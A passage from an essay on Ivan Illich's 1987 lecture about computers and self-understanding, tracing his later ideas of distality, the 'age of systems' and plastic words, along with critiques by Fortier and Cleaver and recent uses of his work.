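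One could object that English speakers have long said a house faces the street without imagining that it looks out. But Merleau-Ponty's essay gives Illich a better argument than his visceral reaction does. Merleau-Ponty was struck that a human body sees, can be seen, and can see itself seeing. When two people face each other, each sees someone who is looking back, whereas a person at a screen sees but is not seen. Illich's objection would apply equally to a reader and a page, however, and he doesn't object to pages. He would probably say that a page leads back to somebody who once had something to say. But the same is true of most of what Frank found in the data banks, since people had written it.

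Illich thought "to interface" was the right verb for what goes on between eye and screen. He said that it did not exist when Merleau-Ponty was writing in 1959, that Marshall McLuhan created it ten years later, and that within a year psychologists, engineers, photographers and linguists were all using it. Merriam-Webster's *Interface* entry dates the noun to 1882 and the verb to 1962, and DOGOnews' *interface* entry dates the verb to 1967. Illich is therefore probably right that Merleau-Ponty had no such verb, even though Merleau-Ponty's essay dates from after 1959, but both entries date the verb earlier than 1969, when Illich said McLuhan created it.

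McLuhan did not invent the noun "interface" either, and never claimed to. The translation company EVS Translations traces it to James Bottomley's *Hydrostatics* (1882), where it means a surface that separates two adjoining portions of a substance. In the quotations that Kuhns collected, McLuhan credits the word to modern physics in 1962 and to chemistry in a 1967 magazine article about love. He liked it because it suggested touch, with two surfaces rubbing together until they react and merge. Illich's attribution is odd because he treats the word as a term for contact between bodiless people, while McLuhan had used it to talk about sex.

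The mistake barely weakens Illich's point. An interface in Bottomley's sense is a boundary with nobody on either side, and Illich wanted to describe the screen that way. He thought Frank and Susan could not interface, because Frank would need another person of his own sort for that.

### Illich's remedy

Unlike Merleau-Ponty's sleepers, Illich's can wake up. Illich says that Susan and Frank are both persons, and that each is responsible for the state of mind they live in. Susan can be lucid or sink into sentimentality. Frank can treat the cybernetic metaphor as a tool of analysis that misses more than it models. He can also make fun of it, as Illich says the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm did when he spoke of psychic plumbing. If Frank instead lets it replace all his other metaphors, he is in Berman's dream.

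This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a ruling metaphor, which people mostly use without noticing. A schoolboy can hardly be blamed for a picture of language that he doesn't know he has. Illich might reply that responsibility begins when somebody points the picture out, as Susan clumsily did with her question.

Illich was as worried about Susan's side as about Frank's. He said that when the two states of mind confront each other, either can harden into an ideology. He knew people who reacted to any mention of computers as fundamentalists react to communism, and he recommended that they take a trip through computer-land and have some fun at the controls. He told the educators in his audience that they often forgot computer literacy could serve as an exorcism against the machine's paralysing spell. (The Spanish translation has *deletreo*, the spelling out of letters, which must be a mistranslation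 of "spell".) His advice is sensible, because people who have made a computer do something silly are less likely to regard it as a demon or as a model of the soul.

It is less clear how this would help Frank, who already spends his evenings at the controls and whose skill with the machine has not protected him. Illich relied on the teacher, Susan, to help Frank. He ended the lecture with the hope that she is a friend who looks for Frank's face, and that she may see this search as her vocation. In Berman's version, she had already begun the search by telling Frank to put down his printout and look at her.

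## The lecture's place in Illich's move from tools to systems

In the early 1970s, Illich asked how large and powerful machines could become before they stopped serving their users, a more practical question than the one he later put to the Washington conference. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he counted schools, hospitals and transport networks as tools, along with drills and engines. He argued that each helps people up to a threshold and then starts to defeat its own purpose. Public transport, for example, tends to become compulsory once traffic moves above a certain speed.

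In the book, a convivial tool enlarges its user's competence and freedom without making the user dependent. Jean Robert, a friend and collaborator of Illich's, compares the bicycle with the motor car in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking* (2023). Both relied on the same advances in late nineteenth-century engineering, and cyclists could not make their own ball bearings. But a bicycle adds to what the rider's legs can do, while a car replaces them and then creates a demand for more roads. Robert puts the average speed of motor traffic in large cities with an underground railway at about 9 miles an hour, which a cyclist can easily beat.

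Illich did not think tools were neutral. As *Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence* (2022) points out, good intentions cannot make just any tool convivial. But he assumed that users stand apart from their tools, can see what the tools are doing to them, and can agree on limits. Cayley writes in *Illich as Revolutionary* that Illich hoped to show that two-thirds of humanity could still avoid the industrial age by immediately making a different choice.

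### From fences to self-understanding

*Silence is a Commons* (Illich, 1982), an address given in Tokyo in March 1982, applied this kind of politics to electronics. Illich defined a commons as the part of the environment that people don't own but may by custom use for their households. An oak might give shade to a shepherd, acorns to the neighbours' pigs and firewood to the village widows. Enclosure turned the commons into resources, which owners exploit to make goods for sale.

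Illich thought the same had happened to silence. In 1926, the boat that brought him as a baby to his grandfather's island of Brač, off the Dalmatian coast, also brought the island's first loudspeaker. Until then, he said, the islanders had spoken with more or less equally powerful voices, but now access to a microphone would decide whose voice carried. He feared that computers would do more damage of this kind by making people depend on machines to speak and think, as they already did to move about. Illich idealized the old island, where people with equally loud voices surely did not have equal influence. But he was describing a harm that people can notice and resist, and he asked the Japanese to set political limits on the new devices.

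He also told them that most people would eventually find it intolerable to behave like machines. Frank, the schoolboy in the Washington lecture, tolerates it easily. He doesn't feel silenced or want to be rescued, and his teacher's question only puzzles him. This is the main change in Illich's thinking between the two talks. If a machine damages the way people understand themselves, they may not feel they have lost anything, and so have no reason to demand limits.

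Illich gave up the older way of thinking gradually. In *ABC: The Alphabetization of the Popular Mind* (1988), he and Sanders wrote about technological languages they called "newspeak" and "uniquack". The first name comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a government shrinks the vocabulary so that nobody can think forbidden thoughts. The second is apparently a pun on Univac, an early commercial computer. They thought such language was wearing away literacy and changing people's sense of self and community, which is close to the lecture's argument. But in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times review, they also compare "terminological waste" in everyday conversation to expanses of cement. This comparison treats bad language as visible pollution, which fits the older thinking of the Tokyo address.

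*ABC* offers only limited support for the lecture's claims about the present. As Kirkus Reviews observed, it is more about how written culture developed than about its condition now. Illich's next book on reading was also mostly about the Middle Ages, but in it he changed his account of what the computer was replacing.

### The book and the screen

Illich's *In the Vineyard of the Text* (1993) studies Hugh of Saint Victor, a twelfth-century teacher in Paris. For Hugh, reading was a bodily act. In a passage quoted by Penn State, Illich says that Hugh harvests as he reads and "picks the berries from the lines". Readers moved to the beat of the words and thought of reading as chewing them. Around 1150, a set of innovations produced a page laid out for silent reading. Dougald Hine's *On the other shore of today's Nile* (2025) explains that, for Illich, this kind of book then served as the West's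 "root-metaphor" for eight centuries, until the screen replaced it.

A root-metaphor is much the same as the lecture's ruling metaphor, but Illich had changed the dates. In Washington, he had called the Western mind the product of thousands of years of the alphabet. He now considered a particular kind of page, less than nine hundred years old, decisive. This history is easier to defend, because the new page came only about four and a half centuries before Galileo, while the alphabet is far too old to explain modern science.

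Turing's machine, which is indifferent to meaning, contrasted more clearly with the book than the screen does. A screen can show a film, a spreadsheet or a page of Hugh, and people spend much of their time at screens reading. Anyone who claims that the screen replaced the book therefore has to explain what it does to a text that the paper page did not. Illich looked for the answer in a new relation between the object and its user.

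### Distality and the age of systems

Illich later called the distance between a tool and its user's body "distality". Robert sets out the history behind it in eight points, beginning with the medieval Latin word *instrumentum*. Scholastic philosophers used the word for a thing that carries out somebody's intention, at first God's and later also a human being's. They added an "instrumental cause" to Aristotle's four kinds of cause. On this view, a hammer helps bring about a result the carpenter has in mind.

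Until then, as Illich told a meeting of Catholic philosophers in Los Angeles in March 1996, the Greek word *organon* had meant the hand, the hammer, and the two as a unit. Ferraris (2023), in *The Eclipse of Tools*, a review of Robert's book on the later Illich, describes what followed when people began to think of hand and tool separately. For the Greeks, an axe suited a farmer's hand and a sword the hand of a free-born man. Once a sword was simply an instrument, anyone could pick one up, and people could imagine an army of farmers carrying swords. Robert suspects that the idea made Hugh uneasy. Hugh derived the word "mechanical" from the Greek word for an adulterer, perhaps because a tool separate from its user's hand could be paired with anyone's.

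The age of systems is Illich's later name for the period, beginning around 1980, in which devices stop being tools and absorb their users as components. A carpenter picks up a hammer for their own purpose, drives in a nail and puts the hammer down, after which it needs no further attention. Robert contrasts such tools with the idea that one's body is an immune system. Someone who thinks this way might take tiredness as a sign of weak defences, have a blood test, compare the result with the normal range and start a treatment to bring it back into range. They can't put this description down as they could a hammer, because it applies to the body they live in and clinics keep supplying new readings. Robert says that people who accept such a definition will eventually become a subsystem of a worldwide biomedical system.

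Illich applied the same idea to computers, television and schooling. In *Philosophy... Artifacts... Friendship*, the printed text of the Los Angeles address, he says that an object that becomes a system loses the "otherness" that makes something a tool. He had noticed that objects offering "context-sensitive help" were replacing ones that called for interpretation. He uses stronger wording in the version that The New Atlantis excerpted in *Ivan Illich, “Philosophy… Artifacts… Friendship” (1996)* (2015), where he writes that the new systems "co-opt and integrate their user's hands, ears, and eyes" and that the object "has lost its distality".

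Illich had not gone this far in Washington, where he still treated the computer as a tool that had also become a metaphor. Robert says that in the 1970s Illich thought the tool was a constant of history, and that in the 1980s he saw it had a beginning and an end. The lecture suggests that he was only partway through this change in early 1987.

His advice changed too. In 1987, he recommended that people who hated computers have some fun at the controls. He seems to have acted on this himself, since Robert remembers him teaching the Iranian former minister Majid Rahnema to use one. In the version of the 1996 address excerpted by The New Atlantis, he denies being a technophobe but says he must abstain from artifacts to perceive "the seductiveness of their whispers".

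There are good reasons to doubt that tools and systems differ as sharply as Illich claimed. Comparing a hammer with the immune system is uneven because a hammer is an object and the immune system is a description. A medieval peasant could put down a hammer, but on Illich's own account of lay literacy, even peasants who could not read came to picture the conscience as a written record. They could no more stop picturing it that way than a modern patient can stop thinking in terms of an immune system. If so, people in the age of tools could not escape their culture's descriptions of them either. The fairer comparison is between a hammer and a laptop, which people can also put down.

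Ferraris answers that nobody can put a computer system down, because it is linked to a vast web. A person who closes the laptop still has a bank, an employer and a doctor who keep records on their own computers. This is true, but cars had already had a similar effect. Fragnière (2011), in *The Two Lives of Ivan Illich*, recalls that in 1973 Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for a product that so dominates some part of life that people forget the alternatives. A man who sells his car still lives in a city built for cars. Illich's own examples in 1996 include years of schooling, which existed long before the 1980s. The new devices may well absorb their users more completely than cars and schools did, but that would be a difference of degree.

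Illich also changed the medieval part of the argument. He had believed that the idea of an instrument came from theologians explaining how God acts through the sacraments, which would have made modern technology one more case of something good in Christianity going bad. In 1996, he told the philosophers, "I was wrong", and traced the idea instead to speculation about the angels who, in the scholastic picture of the universe, guided the heavenly bodies on God's behalf. He dated it to around 1240, whereas Robert begins in the twelfth century. Ferraris, writing long after Illich's retraction, still gives the sacraments as the source.

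### Plastic words

The idea of the immune system can affect people in this way only if they have learned to talk about it. Illich's friend Uwe Pörksen, a German linguist, studied how such terms spread and called them "plastic words" in a 1988 book. His examples include "information", "communication", "development" and "system". A plastic word typically starts in ordinary speech, acquires an exact meaning in a science, and then returns to ordinary speech with the authority of the science but without the exact meaning.

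The word "information" meant news or instruction before Shannon used it for a calculable quantity, and it has since returned to everyday speech. A headmaster who says that the school must improve its information flow isn't calculating anything, but he sounds more scientific than if he had said that nobody told the parents about the trip. Such words are also less precise than the ones they replace. Someone who promises to "communicate" could mean that they will tell, ask, warn or apologise.

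Robert complains that plastic words deprive speakers of the power to shape what they mean. Fragnière quotes the historian Barbara Duden's stronger claim that these words can disembody people and "destroy the flesh of the world". Illich was particularly interested in the phrase "a life". People had long spoken of a living man or a living animal, but Fragnière says that in the 1980s medical professionals began to speak of "a life" as a thing in itself, which bioethicists then set out to protect.

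This work usefully extends the lecture by suggesting how the cybernetic mentality could reach people who had never used a computer, including teachers who dislike the machines. In 1996, Illich described students who looked up from a twelfth-century text on friendship and realised what the language of "feedback" and "loop" had done to their capacity to understand it. These students were in his own seminar, reading texts he had chosen, so they were more likely than most to share his view.

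Critics can also test Pörksen's idea by asking speakers what they mean. The word has done the headmaster little harm if he can explain at once that he means telling parents about trips, but Pörksen has a point if he can offer only more words of the same kind. Illich's own vocabulary might not do well in this test. Cleaver, in *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, complains that Illich's 1973 book sometimes defines tools so broadly that the word becomes meaningless. Illich's later word "system" covers Windows 95, television, a school curriculum and the body's defences, and it came to him from the science whose vocabulary he distrusted.

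### Fortier's and Cleaver's objections

The philosopher Martin Fortier admired Illich's early work but thought his later work went wrong. According to Robert, an opponent of Fortier's view, Fortier credited the early Illich with an infallible method of argument. He called it "peirastic", Aristotle's word for arguments that test people by reasoning from what they themselves accept. Illich's comparison of traffic speeds is a good example, because planners build roads to help people travel faster and he could answer them with their own figures. Fortier thought Illich later opened himself to too many irrational influences. He also rejected Illich's idea of distality and predicted that it could be refuted for lack of empirical evidence.

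Robert replies that Illich had changed his subject without abandoning reason. In the 1970s, Illich asked whether institutions delivered what they promised, and found that they often did the opposite. From about 1980, he and Duden asked where people's certainties come from, and how ideas about the body affect how it feels to have one. That question cannot be answered with traffic statistics. Robert also concedes that distality belongs to the most hypothetical and debatable part of Illich's later thought, and promises to separate what may be true in it from what critics may be able to refute.

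Robert explains why Illich needed a different method but does not supply the evidence Fortier wanted. Historians can find some of that evidence by checking what scholastic writers said about hands and hammers, and Illich's retraction over the sacraments shows he was willing to correct himself on such matters. The claim that people's experience of their bodies changed around 1980 is much harder to check. Ferraris quotes Duden's view that medicine before then pictured a body in constant need of treatment, and afterwards a self-regulating person who makes decisions as part of a cybernetic programme. Duden's view concerns what medicine told patients, who may have gone on experiencing their bodies much as before.

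Harry Cleaver, a Marxist economist, criticises Illich on different grounds. He accuses Illich of "technology fetishism", meaning that he looks at the machine and misses the social relations behind it. Illich had written that things are produced because they can be produced. Cleaver answers that firms make only what they can control and sell at a profit. Illich had also called industry an experiment in making machines work for people. Cleaver denies that it ever was, and says employers brought in machines because machines do not talk back or go on strike. He defines capitalism as a way of organising society around endless imposed work, rather than by who owns the factories, and he thinks the Soviet Union organised society this way too.

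Cleaver was writing about *Tools for Conviviality*, but his criticism applies at least as well to the Washington lecture. Illich says nothing about who sold Frank his computer, who charged for the data banks, or why manufacturers gave machines to schools. He also doesn't ask what sort of job Frank's schooling was preparing him for, although an employer might have valued a boy who could assemble clean reports without getting upset. Someone following Cleaver would say that Frank's picture of himself suited his future employers, and that this helps explain why that picture spread.

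The Tokyo address contains the beginnings of a reply. Illich said that political parties had argued for almost a century about who should own resources, and had thereby accepted that land, streets and speech should be resources at all. People who own their computer network might still learn from it to think of conversation as the exchange of messages. This answers critics who care only about ownership, but not Cleaver, who agrees that ownership is secondary and wants to know who benefits from the work. In the loudspeaker story, Illich had at least asked who would get the microphone. He stopped asking this when he moved from speech to self-understanding, which weakens the lecture.

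### Recent uses of the later Illich

Ferraris says that Illich's early books often sold in the hundreds of thousands, while the later ones had print runs of a few thousand. A revival now seems to have begun. American Affairs cites the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's suggestion that Illich's neglected writings may be reaching their "hour of legibility". The programme for a centenary conference near Paris in May 2026, published by Sophiapol, includes a talk on living in the age of systems and another on why cyberspace could not be convivial. The second talk's title links Illich's learning webs to "surveillance capitalism", which suggests that some of his readers are asking about profit.

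Hine uses the later Illich to criticise universities. Illich said in Bremen in the early 1990s that they had become a service for sale, in which astronomers and sociologists alike process data for committees of other data producers. Hine compares academics, who write papers that hardly anyone reads in order to earn careers, to the computers that perform laborious calculations to earn cryptocurrency. Hine himself concludes that once scholarship has become this kind of work, it is only logical for AI bots to replace the human components. His remedy is closer to Illich, who hoped in *In the Vineyard of the Text* for "houses of reading" outside the education system, where a few people with a passion for books would find silence, guidance and company. Hine reports that small schools of this kind are spreading, and he belongs to one in Sweden.

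David Cayley stayed closer to the subject of the lecture in a 2024 conversation that Mars Hill Audio (2026) released after his death in June 2026. He said that Illich had come to question whether computers were tools, and had realised that they were changing people's idea of what it means to be human, so that we now regard ourselves as organic machines. Cayley's account combines the lecture with the later theory, although in 1987 Illich had not yet drawn the conclusion about tools.

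A month before he died, Cayley gave a lecture in Rome, *The Apocalyptic Illich* (2026), in which he placed Illich's late thought in a Christian history. Illich had told him in 1992 that he avoided apocalyptic statements and would "rather stay in history", but five years later he said that the present epoch might be quite close to the end of the world. Cayley stresses the older meaning of "apocalypse", an unveiling. On this reading, Illich thought the modern West was revealing what happens when institutions try to manage a love that no one can manage. Cayley suspects Illich put more weight on his main biblical text, a passage in Second Thessalonians, than it can bear. Near the beginning of the lecture, Cayley lists artificial intelligence with nuclear war and climate change as ways humanity might destroy itself, and says it hardly matters which.
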